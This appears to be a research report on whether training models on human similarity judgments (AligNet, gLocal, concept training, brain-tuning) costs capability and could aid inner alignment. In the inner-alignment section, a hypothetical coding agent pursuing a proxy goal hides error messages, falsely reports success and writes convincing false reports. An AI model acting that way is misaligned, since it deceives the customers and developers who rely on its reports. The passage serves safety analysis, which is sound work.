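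The dollar cost is small in every case. Most of the students had about 87 million parameters and would normally divide each image into 196 patches. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per patch, so one pass needs about 3 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations. A GPU that sustains 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second would finish in under nine hours, which costs about $20 at $2.50 an hour. Even a million steps would cost only about $2,200. Labeling adds little, because the teacher processes each photograph once, without training on it.

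### The same calculation for a language model

If a developer replaced each photograph with a passage of 100 tokens (words or parts of words), ten million triplets would contain 3 billion tokens. Frontier companies rarely publish the size of their training data, but Alibaba said in 2025 that it had trained its open Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens. One pass through the triplets would add less than 0.01% to that total.

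If pretraining on 36 trillion tokens cost $1 billion, one pass through the triplets would cost about $83,000. ReSO's method of protecting existing skills would raise this to about $194,000 if the model trained on as much ordinary text as triplet text and the frozen copy processed the ordinary text too. This assumes that training on a token takes three times as much compute as just processing it. Ten passes would cost less than $2 million, or about 0.2% of the pretraining bill.

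A human term that takes up 1% of every pretraining batch would use 360 billion tokens, 120 times as many as one pass of fine-tuning, and cost $10 million. Adding these tokens to the original training would lengthen a 100-day run by one day. If they replaced ordinary text instead, the run would take no longer, but the model would learn from 1% less of that text.

| Option | Tokens for the human term | Cost if pretraining costs $1 billion |
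|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, one pass | 3 billion | $83,000 |
| Fine-tuning with equal ordinary text and a frozen copy, one pass | 3 billion | $194,000 |
| 1% of every pretraining batch | 360 billion | $10 million |

The 1% option would also need 1.2 billion different triplets to avoid repetition, so a surrogate teacher would have to supply nearly all the labels. Forming triplets from passages already in the batch might take less compute, because the model computes representations for those passages anyway. A set of 1,000 passages yields more than 160 million possible triplets. The main extra work would then be running the teacher on the same text. AligNet did not test this approach, and the triplets would overlap so heavily that each would add little new information.

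Trial runs could easily cost more than the term itself. Five small pretraining runs to choose λ, each using 1% of the full run's compute, would cost $50 million. That would pay for more than 250 single-pass fine-tuning runs on the full-size model, even including the cost of the ordinary text and the frozen copy.

Mistakes are also cheaper to correct in fine-tuning. A developer that discovers flawed human data or a wrong λ can return to the saved weights and try again for a few hundred thousand dollars. If the human term had been used in pretraining, the developer would have to repeat much of a billion-dollar run or accept the flaw. A cautious developer would therefore start with fine-tuning and move the term into pretraining only if smaller experiments showed a benefit that fine-tuning could not provide.

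## Measuring the effect on capability in vision models

Training image models on human similarity judgments has improved performance on some tests and reduced it on others. AligNet, the most thoroughly tested version, raised accuracy on most tests and lowered it on a few, so its average alignment tax is negative. But its student models would have made most of their gains in one-shot classification without any human data, so the judgments themselves add much less accuracy than the headline results suggest.

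### AligNet's gains and losses

Muttenthaler and colleagues tested how useful a network's representations are for new tasks by freezing the network and training a linear classifier on its vectors. With one labeled picture per class, AligNet raised accuracy in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. The datasets covered subjects such as birds, flowers and scenes. DINOv2, a model that learned from images without labels, became 2.7 times as accurate on a dataset of pets.

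The team also used BREEDS, a group of four datasets that test whether a classifier trained on some members of a category can recognize others. For example, it might learn "dog" from Dalmatians and schnauzers, then be tested on poodles and German shepherds. Every model improved on all four datasets.

BREEDS tests something close to what AligNet trains directly. A network trained from random weights on only AligNet triplets did as well as the pretrained models on two of the four BREEDS datasets. On one-shot ImageNet classification, however, it reached only about 27%, versus 56% for a fine-tuned SigLIP model of the same size. Learning human-like similarities helps a model with broad categories but doesn't replace ordinary pretraining.

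Muttenthaler and colleagues then tested the models on harder or corrected versions of ImageNet. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.6 percentage points across all models and versions.

| Test set | What it contains | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet ReaL | The original photographs with corrected labels | +1.5 points |
| ImageNet-A | Natural photographs that models tend to misclassify | +5.6 points |
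| ImageNet-C | Noisy, blurred or otherwise corrupted photographs | +1.8 points, but SigLIP models fell slightly |
| ImageNet-R | Drawings, sculptures and other renditions | +1.4 points, but SigLIP models fell slightly |

CapPa, a model that learned by writing captions, gained 9.5 points on ImageNet-A. The researchers explain the mixed results on the last two test sets by saying that AligNet gives a model clearer concepts, which do not help when blur or an unusual artistic style causes the mistake.

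Another loss appeared on BAPPS, which tests whether a model judges small distorted image patches as people do. DINOv1, the predecessor of DINOv2, got significantly worse, although its scores fell by less than a point. Most of the other models improved slightly. The test used the networks' early layers, which AligNet does not train directly, so any change in either direction would probably be small.

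Some methods that make networks more robust clearly lower their ordinary accuracy. One is adversarial training, in which a network trains on deliberately misleading images. In survey figures that Muttenthaler and colleagues quote, it lowered a standard classifier's accuracy on ImageNet from 75.7% to 73.4%. The same kind of classifier scored 77.6% with AligNet, but the AligNet team trained its own copy, so some of the difference may come from other details of training.

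### How much of the gain came from human data

All the AligNet gains so far are relative to the base model before fine-tuning. But AligNet gives the student both human similarity judgments and a teacher that is larger than most of the students and was trained on a huge collection of captioned images. A student could improve just by imitating a better model (distillation).

Muttenthaler and colleagues separated the two effects with a control they named UnAligNet. They left out the map that fits the teacher to the THINGS answers, so the teacher's labels contained no human odd-one-out data. They then trained the students on triplets from this unaligned teacher as before.

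UnAligNet students achieved most of the one-shot improvement. Human alignment added slightly more, and AligNet students outperformed UnAligNet students in 80 of 110 combinations of model and dataset. If the human data made no difference, an advantage this consistent would appear less than 1% of the time.

The benefit of the human data is therefore the difference between AligNet and UnAligNet. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a base model scores 40%, an UnAligNet student 47% and an AligNet student 48%. The AligNet student gains eight points over the base model, but the UnAligNet student gains seven without any human similarity judgments, so the human data adds only one point.

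The cost should be counted in the same way. A developer who uses an unaligned teacher still has to form triplets and fine-tune the student, so the human version adds only the cost of the judgments, the VICE model and the linear map. For photographs of objects, both this added cost and the benefit are small. Judgments about plans would cost far more, and vision experiments can't show how much accuracy those judgments would add.

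This also weakens the argument that the method's gains justify its cost, because distillation without human data achieves most of those gains at a lower cost.

The control covers only one-shot classification, so it doesn't show how much of the 5.6 points on ImageNet-A came from the human data. That data may have mattered more on BREEDS. Some students outperformed the teacher on one of the four datasets, and the teacher itself improved on all four after fine-tuning on AligNet. The teacher had no better model to imitate, although practice on well-chosen triplets could also have helped.

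Human data made a much larger difference to how closely the students agreed with people. The table shows how often four of the students picked the same odd one out as people on THINGS.

| Student model | Base model | Teacher without human data | AligNet | Points added by human data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classifier (ViT-B) | 34.9% | 47.5% | 60.5% | 13.0 |
| CapPa | 40.6% | 47.0% | 62.1% | 15.1 |
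| DINOv2 | 51.2% | 49.5% | 62.1% | 12.6 |
| SigLIP | 43.2% | 46.4% | 62.5% | 16.1 |

Even here, the ImageNet classifier got about half of its improvement from the unaligned teacher. Human data also helped less with fine distinctions, adding only three points for the same classifier on Levels triplets that show three images from one category. Still, when the researchers showed people cases in which an AligNet model and an unaligned control model disagreed, every participant sided with the AligNet model more often.

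So the human data adds little accuracy, but it provides human-like similarities that distillation alone does not. None of these accuracy tests measure whether those similarities make a model safer.

### Other ways of adding human judgments

The largest measured tax comes from the naive transformation in the 2023 study by Muttenthaler and colleagues. For one CLIP model, it cut average accuracy from 67.7% to 47.6% when the classifier had five examples per class. The gLocal transformation, which preserves nearest neighbors, raised accuracy to 69.9%. Both transformed models agreed with people on about 60% of THINGS triplets, so a developer who watched only that score would have missed the 20-point loss. The content of the human answers also mattered. When the researchers fitted gLocal to answers that deliberately differed from people's choices, the representations either didn't change or became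 substantially worse for later tasks.

Different kinds of judgment help with different tasks. *When Does Perceptual Alignment Benefit Vision Representations?* (Sundaram, Fu and colleagues, 2024) used a dataset called NIGHTS, in which people saw an image and two variations of it, differing in features such as pose, layout, color and the number of objects, and chose the more similar variation. Fine-tuning on these choices improved counting in 35 of 36 comparisons, depth estimation in 27 of 36, and segmentation (marking out the objects in an image) in 16 of 20. It also made every main model better at finding the same item of clothing in another photograph. However, accuracy on ordinary natural-image classification fell in 35 of 42 cases, by as much as 6.7 points. Fine-tuning on the same number of THINGS triplets made counting and clothing retrieval worse. Longer training did not help, because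 the retrieval gain began to shrink after about 1,000 steps. The training loss had no term like AligNet's to keep the model near its original state, which may explain part of the damage. A developer who wanted to keep all of these abilities might have to buy several kinds of judgments and balance them.

Training meant to make a model more human-like can also improve its performance without making its behavior more human-like. In *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2023) had people learn by trial and error which of two cartoon dinosaurs would like the object in a picture, or which of two pictures carried the larger reward. No picture appeared twice, so people had to generalize. The researchers then measured how well networks' representations predicted people's choices. They tested gLocal, a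 NIGHTS-based method called DreamSim, and Harmonization, which trains a network to rely on the parts of an image that people rely on. None of the three consistently made models more human-like, and DreamSim made them less so. Harmonization and gLocal did raise average accuracy on the tasks, so better accuracy after such training is not evidence that a model has become more human-like.

### How an average can hide a tax

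A good average can hide a loss in an ability that a developer sells, as the 2023 results for a CLIP model trained on two billion captioned images show. The table shows the model's accuracy with five examples per class, before and after Muttenthaler and colleagues applied gLocal.

| Task | Before | After | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 broad categories (Entity-13) | 65.98% | 71.24% | +5.26 |
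| 30 narrower categories (Entity-30) | 65.64% | 67.93% | +2.29 |
| 20 groups of everyday objects and animals | 72.43% | 73.48% | +1.05 |
| The 100 individual classes in those groups | 79.01% | 78.48% | −0.53 |
| Scenes | 71.62% | 72.62% | +1.00 |
| Textures | 69.49% | 68.44% | −1.05 |
| Average | 70.70% | 72.03% | +1.34 |

Accuracy rose on average, but about two-thirds of the gain came from Entity-13. A company that sells software for inspecting fabric would care mainly about textures, where accuracy fell. If textures brought in 80% of its revenue and the other five tasks 4% each, its average accuracy, weighted by revenue, would fall by about half a point.

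Counting how many tests improved has a similar weakness. If 32 of 40 tests improved, the count doesn't show how much the other eight changed, and one severe loss could matter more to a developer than all 32 gains.

An alignment tax can also go unnoticed if the tests don't cover the affected abilities. Apart from BAPPS, AligNet's capability tests were all classification tasks, which would not reveal a loss in counting or in finding matching items. Sundaram and colleagues found that both abilities got worse after direct training on THINGS. AligNet uses the THINGS answers differently and may avoid this loss, but a developer selling a model for either task would have to check.

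Looking for the worst result can mislead a developer, because some scores fall by chance. If a developer runs 40 tests and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, an undamaged model will fail two of them on average. The developer can repeat the failed tests with new random seeds and fresh examples. This adds to the cost of evaluation, but rejecting a good model because of one unlucky result could cost more.

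With a linear map, a developer can avoid some losses by keeping both sets of vectors, using the mapped ones for broad categories and the originals for textures. Fine-tuning changes the network itself, so the developer would have to run two models to do the same. Any safety benefit would then apply only to the tasks the human-aligned model handles.

### When a model only looks human-aligned

Human-likeness scores can also mislead, especially when researchers fit a linear map before testing. Suppose a network represents texture strongly and the difference between animals and plants only faintly. A fitted map can amplify the faint feature and shrink the strong one. The mapped vectors for a lizard and a fish will then be close together, matching how people group them, even though the network itself still relies mostly on texture.

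Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, studied how much such a fit can hide differences between models. They fitted maps for 20 vision models to the THINGS answers. Several models with different designs and training then predicted people's choices nearly as well as the noise ceiling allowed, and none was clearly best.

The researchers next tested whether a high score identifies the right model when they already know which model is right. They used one fitted model to generate artificial odd-one-out answers, with as much random variation as human answers have. They then fitted new maps to these answers for all 20 models, including the one that had generated them. If the scores were reliable, that model should have predicted the answers best.

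With 100,000 triplets, the model that had generated the answers came first less than half the time. Even with 4.2 million, nearly as many as THINGS contains, it came first in fewer than 80% of cases. Guessing would be right 5% of the time, so the scores contain some information, but the errors were systematic, with one CLIP model often coming first on answers that another model had generated.

Less flexible maps made the models easier to tell apart but worse at predicting people. Avitan and Golan tested every map on images it had not been fitted to, so memorization does not explain the high scores. High scores after fitting show that the networks contain human-like information that a map can extract, but not that the networks organize their own concepts as people do.

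This matters most for a developer who only adds a linear map to a finished model, which is cheap but leaves the network unchanged. Researchers scored the fine-tuned students using the students' own representations, without fitting another map, so those scores are better evidence that the network changed.

AligNet also brought the models' uncertainty closer to people's, as measured by response times that its training did not use. Muttenthaler and colleagues recorded how long people took over each Levels triplet, since people tend to hesitate when they are unsure. For triplets from broadly different categories, the correlation between the base models' uncertainty and people's response times was at most 0.18. After AligNet training, it was about 0.5 for every model. Training with the unaligned teacher instead raised the correlation less in most models and lowered it in DINOv2.

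Models can score higher than individual people on some measures of human likeness. On the same broad triplets, AligNet models matched the majority answer 66–69% of the time, compared with 62% for individual participants. One person's answers reflect personal habits and occasional mistakes, which a model trained on millions of answers can average out. A model that predicts the majority well may still imitate any one person poorly.

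Different measures of human-likeness can conflict. Demircan and colleagues compared many networks' scores on their learning tasks with the networks' scores on other tests. The learning-task scores correlated with scores on the THINGS odd-one-out task (0.54) and a separate set of similarity ratings (0.35), but not with NIGHTS. The correlation was −0.48 with ClickMe, a dataset of the image regions that people find important for recognizing objects, so networks that looked more human on the learning tasks tended to look less human on ClickMe. A developer could therefore improve its chosen score while making a model less human-like in a way that matters more for safety.

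## Whether the results carry over to frontier language models

Nobody appears to have published a test of a human-representational regularizer on a frontier language model. Among the closest experiments with published model sizes, the largest models had about 8 billion parameters, and the experiments at that size used synonyms chosen by language models instead of human judgments. A developer would therefore have to extrapolate from smaller models, and it is unclear whether the benefit grows or shrinks as models improve.

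### Do larger image models gain more?

Muttenthaler and colleagues trained three image classifiers of different sizes on ImageNet, then fine-tuned each with AligNet. The second column of the table shows how much their accuracy rose on average across several datasets when a linear classifier had ten labeled examples per class. The other columns show agreement with people on THINGS.

| Parameters | Average 10-shot gain | THINGS, base model | THINGS, teacher without human data | THINGS, AligNet | Points added by human data |
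|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 million | 2.4 points | 39.28% | 49.97% | 59.44% | 9.47 |
| 87 million | 6.3 points | 34.92% | 47.47% | 60.45% | 12.98 |
| 305 million | 8.3 points | 34.84% | 49.30% | 60.75% | 11.45 |

The largest model gained the most accuracy, but the growth was slowing. Each doubling in size added about 2 points between the small and medium models and about 1.1 between the medium and large ones. The human data contributed most to THINGS agreement in the medium model, rather than the largest.

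Muttenthaler and colleagues suggest that a larger model can absorb the extra information more easily. But the larger classifiers also had more to correct. Before fine-tuning, they agreed with people less than the smallest did and scored lower on BREEDS, the test of broad categories. After AligNet, the order on BREEDS reversed. All three had learned from the same 1.28 million photographs, which may have been too few for the larger ones. Developers normally train larger language models on more data, so a frontier model might not have this weakness.

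Among models of the same size, stronger ones gained less from AligNet. CLIP, SigLIP and SigLIP2 are similar, successive models, each usually better than the one before. Of the three, CLIP gained the most and SigLIP2 the least. SigLIP2 still improved on most few-shot and BREEDS tests, but on the harder versions of ImageNet the effect was negligible or harmful. The teacher, the largest model in the study at about 400 million parameters, did best on BREEDS before fine-tuning and gained the least from it.

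If the benefit depends on capacity, a frontier model should gain more than any of these image models did, making the performance tax even more negative. If AligNet mostly repairs weak representations, a frontier model should gain little and might lose accuracy on some tasks, as SigLIP2 did. Both effects could be real, because the first comparison varied size and the second varied starting ability. Neither comparison tested a model that is both larger and stronger, as a frontier model is.

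The second possibility seems more likely for a frontier developer. Successive versions of a language model differ in training as well as size, much as SigLIP2 differs from SigLIP. A frontier company also has no better model to imitate, so the closest comparison is the AligNet teacher, which improved slightly but consistently on BREEDS.

However, even a strong model can become much more human-like, as SigLIP did. A frontier developer might therefore get the change that could matter for safety, but could no longer count on better performance to offset the expense.

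### How human-like are language models already?

The regularizer would also help less if ordinary training made language models' representations human-like. Muttenthaler and colleagues found in 2022 that a vision model's size had almost no effect on how human-like its representations were, but language models may differ because they learn from text in which people describe how things relate.

In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) compared 77 open models with 100 million to 42 billion parameters. They chose 128 objects from THINGS and asked each model 35,000 times which of two objects was more similar to a third. They used each model's answers to place the objects in a 30-dimensional space, with similar objects close together. They then rotated, shifted and scaled each model's map to fit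 one made from human answers, and measured how much of the variation in the human map it explained.

The table shows how several features of the models related to that score. The last column comes from a regression that included all the features.

| Feature | On its own | With the other features held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | Higher scores | Strongest predictor (coefficient 0.13) |
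| Width of the main representation | Correlation 0.54 | 0.048 |
| Width of the feed-forward layers | Correlation 0.40 | 0.049 |
| Maximum context length | Correlation 0.35 | 0.042 |
| Number of parameters | Correlation 0.45 | No significant effect |
| Amount of training text | Correlation 0.33 | No significant effect |
| Training on images as well as text | No significant effect | −0.102 |

Larger models tended to be more human-like, but the number of parameters had no additional predictive value once the regression included the other features. Enlarging a model could still change its human-likeness, because larger models are usually wider and width still predicted human-likeness. The models also differed in many ways at once, so the study cannot show the effect of changing only one feature.

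The effect of instruction tuning is also hard to interpret. Training a model to follow instructions might reorganize its concepts, or it might just make the model better at answering the researchers' questions. A model that often misunderstands the question will produce a poor map even if its internal representations are human-like. Studdiford and colleagues found a correlation of 0.68 between human-likeness and scores on an instruction-following test, which fits either explanation.

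More capable models were not always more human-like. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model that scored 90.9 on the reasoning benchmark BIG-Bench Hard, matched the human map less well than some open models with much lower benchmark scores. FastText, a much smaller and older system that gives each word one fixed vector, also did notably well. Across the open models, BIG-Bench Hard scores correlated strongly with human-likeness (0.74), but GPT-5.4's result shows that this trend may not continue to the frontier.

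The models' maps matched people's better for furniture and containers than for animals and food. A developer who wanted a model to learn rules about the treatment of animals would therefore need to check that category separately.

Muttenthaler and colleagues tested two Gemini models on Levels, so the models can be compared directly with AligNet. The table shows how often each model chose the same odd one out as the majority of participants.

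| Images in the triplet | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | AligNet models | One person compared with the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three broadly different categories | 55.0% | 61.3% | 65.7–68.6% | 61.9% |
| All from one category | 58.8% | 61.3% | 58.9–62.9% | 65.9% |
| Two from one category, one from another | 89.2% | 89.9% | 93.1–94.2% | 89.2% |

On the broadest triplets, Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the majority almost as often as an individual person did. AligNet models scored 4 to 7 points higher. When all three images came from one category, Gemini 2.5 Pro outperformed five of the seven AligNet models.

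A regularizer would have much less to correct in Gemini 2.5 Pro than in the image classifiers. The 305-million-parameter classifier gained 33 points on the broadest triplets, rising from 35.5% to 68.6%. If AligNet training also brought Gemini 2.5 Pro to 68.6%, it would gain about 7 points. Google has since replaced both Gemini models, so the gap may now be smaller, but the GPT-5.4 result is a reason not to assume so.

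These scores measure different things, because the researchers calculated the AligNet models' choices from their representations, while Gemini answered a written question. A language model may have learned that people would group a dog with a fish and give that answer, even if its internal representations are arranged differently. It may also rely on different similarities when it plans or acts. Good answers on Levels therefore do not show that a model already has the internal structure the regularizer is meant to produce.

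### Training language models to predict concepts

*Learning Concepts, Not Tokens* changes the next-word objective. Ordinary training rewards a language model only for predicting the exact word in the text. If the text says a sticker can be "placed" somewhere, the model gets no credit for predicting "attached" or "put". The researchers instead gave credit for any word in a set of suitable synonyms.

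They first had each model list its 100 most likely words at the position of a noun, verb or adjective. They then selected synonyms in one of two ways. One method kept words whose representations were close to that of the original, and the other asked an instruction-tuned version of the model to choose. The loss for each of these positions was:

loss = (1 − λ) × [−log P(original word)] + λ × [−log P(any word in the set)]

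Suppose the original word is "placed", and a model gives it a probability of 20%, "attached" 15% and "put" 10%. The ordinary loss is −log 0.20, or 1.61, and the concept loss, which adds the probabilities of all three words, is −log 0.45, or 0.80. At λ = 0.5, the combined loss is about 1.20. At λ = 1, the loss no longer favors the original word over its synonyms.

The researchers used human similarity judgments only to test the result, not to compute this loss, so the method is related to the human-representational regularizer but not an example of it. They trained nine base models from the Llama, Qwen and Falcon families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on about 2 million tokens of web text. Each run took two hours or less on one GPU.

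Concept training made the models' sentence representations match human ratings of sentence similarity more closely. The next table shows the improvement at λ = 1 over models trained on the same text with the ordinary objective. Scores are correlations multiplied by 100. The synonyms came from the first method.

| Family | Smallest model (1–1.7 billion) | Middle model (3–4 billion) | Largest model (7–8 billion) |
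|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | +0.97 | +0.93 | +0.45 |
| Qwen | +4.30 | +1.90 | +1.85 |
| Falcon | +0.76 | +1.48 | +1.36 |
| Average | +2.01 | +1.44 | +1.22 |

The average gain falls as model size increases, but mostly because of the smallest Qwen model. With the second method of choosing synonyms, the averages are 1.87, 1.30 and 1.90, with no clear trend. These results do not support predicting that a frontier model would gain more, or that it would gain nothing.

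Two of the more informative controls suggest that the meanings of the synonyms matter. Replacing the synonyms with random words made the representations worse, and the damage grew with λ. Giving nouns, verbs and adjectives more weight in the ordinary loss did not produce the same agreement with people. Very little data was enough, since applying the concept loss to one word in each passage worked about as well as applying it to all of them.

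The concept-trained models were worse overall than the ordinary ones at predicting the next word. Researchers measure this with perplexity, and a model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. The concept-trained models had lower perplexity on nouns, verbs and adjectives, but their perplexity over all words was about 1 to 2 points higher. A rise from 12 to 13.5, for example, would lower the typical probability given to the correct next word from 8.3% to 7.4%.

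Overall perplexity was about the same as before any extra training, so the researchers describe the loss as modest. A frontier developer would consider the loss larger, because the same computing could have gone into ordinary training that lowered perplexity. On multiple-choice tests, concept training slightly improved answers to science and factual questions and made no difference on common-sense questions. Concept training therefore carried a performance tax on next-word prediction but not on these tests.

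The tests also left out much of what frontier companies sell. The researchers used passages of at most 256 tokens and did not study instruction-tuned models or open-ended writing. Code could be a particular problem, because replacing one name in a program with a synonym usually breaks it. A developer would probably have to turn the concept loss off for code or show that it did no harm there.

### Training a commercial model on human ratings

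Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, a commercial OpenAI model whose size is not public. The training data were people's ratings of how strongly words relate to senses such as hearing and to actions of body parts such as the hand. They then calculated the distances between words from the model's ratings and compared them with the distances from human ratings. For English words, fine-tuning raised the correlation between the two sets of distances from 0.19 to 0.72.

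A model tuned on English ratings also improved on Dutch words, from 0.13 to 0.64. But a version tuned on questions and answers about the senses improved little when asked for ratings, and it did no better than the original model on several of the individual senses and actions.

These results show that developers can make a commercial model's answers much more human-like with a modest amount of data. They do not show that its internal representations changed in the same way, because Wu and colleagues built their comparison from the ratings the model wrote. The weak transfer between formats is a concern for the safety argument because a model might learn human-like similarities for one kind of question and not use them when it chooses an action.

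### What brain recordings add

*When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (Merlin and Toneva, 2026) tested whether language models need the information they share with the brain. It used BERT, GPT-2 small and the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, together with fMRI recordings of people reading a Harry Potter chapter or stories from a radio program.

To remove the shared information, they added a component that learned to predict brain activity from the language model's representations. They reversed the component's training signal before passing it to the language model, so the component kept getting better at predicting brain activity while the language model changed in ways that made this harder. They also trained the language model with an ordinary language-modeling loss at the same time to preserve its ability to predict words.

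The researchers trained three versions of each model:

| Version | Recordings | Effect of training on the language model |
|---|---|---|
| Brain-misaligned | Matched to the text | Makes brain activity harder to predict |
| Brain-preserving (the control) | In shuffled order | Uses the same reversed signal, but with no real link between text and brain |
| Brain-tuned | Matched to the text | Makes brain activity easier to predict |

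They compared the versions on more than 200 datasets that test grammar, meaning and other aspects of language. Overall, the brain-misaligned models did worse than the control, even though both predicted words about equally well. A developer who watched only the next-word loss would have missed the decline. The effect was clear for BERT and Llama, but for GPT-2 it fell just short of statistical significance with one set of recordings. With the other set, where the method had removed less of the brain-related information, GPT-2's results were inconsistent.

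The reverse conclusion, that adding brain data would improve a good model, does not necessarily follow. Activity in the brain's language areas depends on the grammar and meaning of what a person reads, so removing everything that predicts this activity probably removes some of the model's knowledge of both. The experiment shows that the two kinds of information overlap, but a frontier model may already have learned nearly all of the useful part from text.

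The brain-tuned models provide more direct evidence. They outperformed the control in every combination of model and recordings, especially on grammar and meaning. But the control had gone through the reversed training with shuffled recordings, which may itself have harmed its performance. Compared with the original pretrained models, the brain-tuned models did better in most combinations and worse in some. The original model is the right baseline for an alignment tax, so the evidence for a bonus is weaker than the comparison with the control suggests.

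Moussa and Toneva brain-tuned speech models with 90 million parameters, changing fewer than 1% of those parameters. Tuning improved the models' predictions of activity in the brain's language areas by up to 50%. The tuned models never did worse than the original at identifying speech sounds or classifying sentences by their phonetic type. Their predictions of activity in the auditory cortex got slightly worse, perhaps because the language areas dominated the training.

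However, the speech models also improved on those two tasks when they were trained to reproduce the representations of Llama 2, a text model with 7 billion parameters. With enough recordings, brain-tuning matched this improvement but did not exceed it. A developer interested only in performance could therefore use a language model as the teacher and avoid paying for brain scans. As with AligNet, the human data was not necessary for most of the gain. A frontier language model would also have less to learn about meaning from such training than a small speech model does.

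### The largest models tried

| Experiment | Largest model | Source of the training signal |
|---|---|---|
| AligNet | About 400 million parameters | A teacher fitted to human similarity judgments |
| Brain-tuned speech models | 90 million | fMRI recordings |
| Brain-tuned language models | 1 billion | fMRI recordings |
| Concept training | 8 billion | Synonyms chosen by language models |
| Fine-tuning on sensory ratings | Not public (GPT-4o-mini) | Human ratings, with no penalty on representations |

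A trillion-parameter model would be 125 times as large as the largest concept-trained model and 1,000 times as large as the largest brain-tuned one. Just as importantly, the language models in the concept and brain experiments had not gone through the long reinforcement learning that frontier companies use to train agents.

### Does the change survive further training?

One round of fine-tuning is enough only if later training leaves the human-like structure in place. The only direct evidence comes from an additional experiment in *Learning Concepts, Not Tokens*. After concept training, the researchers froze each model and trained a small set of additional weights on top. Each of the 50,000 training examples contained a sentence, a statement that followed from it, and a statement that contradicted it. The training moved the sentence's representation closer to that of the first statement and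 further from that of the second.

For the nine models in the earlier table, the average lead of concept training over ordinary training fell from 1.6 points to 0.1 after the new training. The concept-trained version of the smallest Qwen model went from 4.3 points ahead to 0.3 behind. The new training also repaired the models damaged by random synonyms. One of them had scored 30 points below the concept-trained version of the same model but finished slightly above it.

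This was an unusually hard test, because the new training directly taught the ability the researchers measured. All the models improved so much, often from around 50 to around 80, that any earlier difference between them might no longer have shown. The original weights were also frozen while the added weights were trained, so the structure from concept training may still have been present in the original weights. Training on an unrelated task, such as programming, might have preserved more of the advantage.

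Nobody appears to have tested whether human-like structure survives long reinforcement learning. Studdiford and colleagues studied a related question in a few open models with released versions from several stages of training. Agreement with people rose after training on example answers and again after training on preferences between answers. Reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards, such as correct solutions to math problems, had a smaller effect.

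That result is mildly encouraging, since it gives no sign that reinforcement learning made these models much less human-like. But the models were never trained with a human term, so they had no added structure to lose. Their reinforcement learning was probably also much shorter than a frontier company's. An agent that trains for months on programming and other long tasks gets no reward for keeping lizards close to other animals in its representations, and might lose that structure if a different one works better.

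A developer could keep the human term active during reinforcement learning, perhaps with little extra computation. The larger risk is to performance, because the term would hinder any improvement that moves the model's representations away from the human pattern. A low λ might not preserve the human-like structure, while a high one might make the agent less capable. None of these experiments measured that trade-off, which could be the largest part of the alignment tax at frontier scale.

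## Checking whether it helps inner alignment

Nobody appears to have tested whether training a model on human similarity judgments makes it more likely to pursue the goal its developers intended. In the closest experiments, giving simple agents more human-like representations usually helped them learn human values. There are several reasons to doubt that these results extend to inner alignment.

### From similar concepts to intended goals

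Suppose a company wants working software, so it trains a coding agent to fix bugs and rewards it whenever a customer accepts the fix. During training, customers test every fix carefully, so the agent earns the same reward whether its goal is working software or the customer's acceptance. Acceptance is a proxy goal because it fits the training data but is not what the company wants. After release, some customers can't check the code. An agent that pursues working software still fixes their bugs, while one that pursues acceptance may hide the error message and report success.

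The safety argument for the regularizer combines four claims about such an agent:

| Claim | What it would mean for the coding agent | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Human-like similarity | It groups bugs as programmers do | Measured in image models |
| Robust perception | It still recognizes bugs in unfamiliar code | Measured in image models, with some losses |
| Faster learning of human values | It needs fewer examples to learn which fixes customers value | Measured in simple agents and robot reward models |
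| Intended goals | It tries to make the software work even if nobody checks | None found |

Evidence for one claim does not establish the next. In the 2023 image study, the naive transformation made a model's similarities much more human-like but its classification much worse. An agent that recognizes bugs reliably may not know which bugs matter to customers. An agent that has learned exactly what customers value could use that knowledge to write convincing false reports.

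### An experiment with fifty actions

In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024) tested whether judging similarity as humans do helps an agent learn human values. They wrote short descriptions of 50 actions, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper or asking a police officer for directions. Two hundred people gave about 28,000 ratings of how similar pairs of actions were. Another 200 people each rated the actions from 0 to 100 on one of ten values, including morality, honesty and fairness, with 20 people per value.

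The agents played a multi-armed bandit, a game in which a player repeatedly chooses among options and sees only the reward for the option it chose. Each agent received a kernel, a table of similarities between every pair of actions, taken from one of 20 language models. The table never changed. Its agreement with the human similarity ratings ranged from 0.06 to 0.40, depending on the model. Each game then went as follows:

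1. The researchers set aside 25 actions for learning. At each of 1,000 steps, they offered the agent ten of these.
2. The agent estimated the reward for each action from the rewards it had already received for similar ones.
3. It chose by Thompson sampling, which means drawing a random value from the plausible range for each action and taking the action with the highest draw. This way, the agent sometimes tries actions it is unsure about.
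4. It received the average human rating of the chosen action, plus a little noise, and updated its estimates. An action rated below 50 counted as bad.
5. Finally, the agent chose among the other 25 actions without any further learning.

The researchers ran 100 games per language model and measured the correlation between the models' agreement with people and the agents' results. In the table, a positive correlation with reward is good, as is a negative correlation with bad actions.

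| Human value | Reward while learning | Bad actions while learning | Reward on new actions | Bad actions on new actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.63 | −0.69 |
| Compassion | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.53 | −0.56 |
| Fairness | 0.15 | −0.18 | 0.35 | −0.34 |
| Honesty | 0.08 | −0.12 | 0.41 | −0.29 |
| Integrity | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.61 | −0.51 |
| Loyalty | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.60 | −0.56 |
| Enjoyability | 0.31 | −0.15 | 0.23 | −0.22 |
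| Effect on social status | 0.13 | −0.19 | 0.55 | −0.66 |
| Effect on popularity | 0.24 | −0.20 | 0.45 | −0.58 |
| Difficulty | 0.13 | −0.17 | −0.24 | 0.22 |

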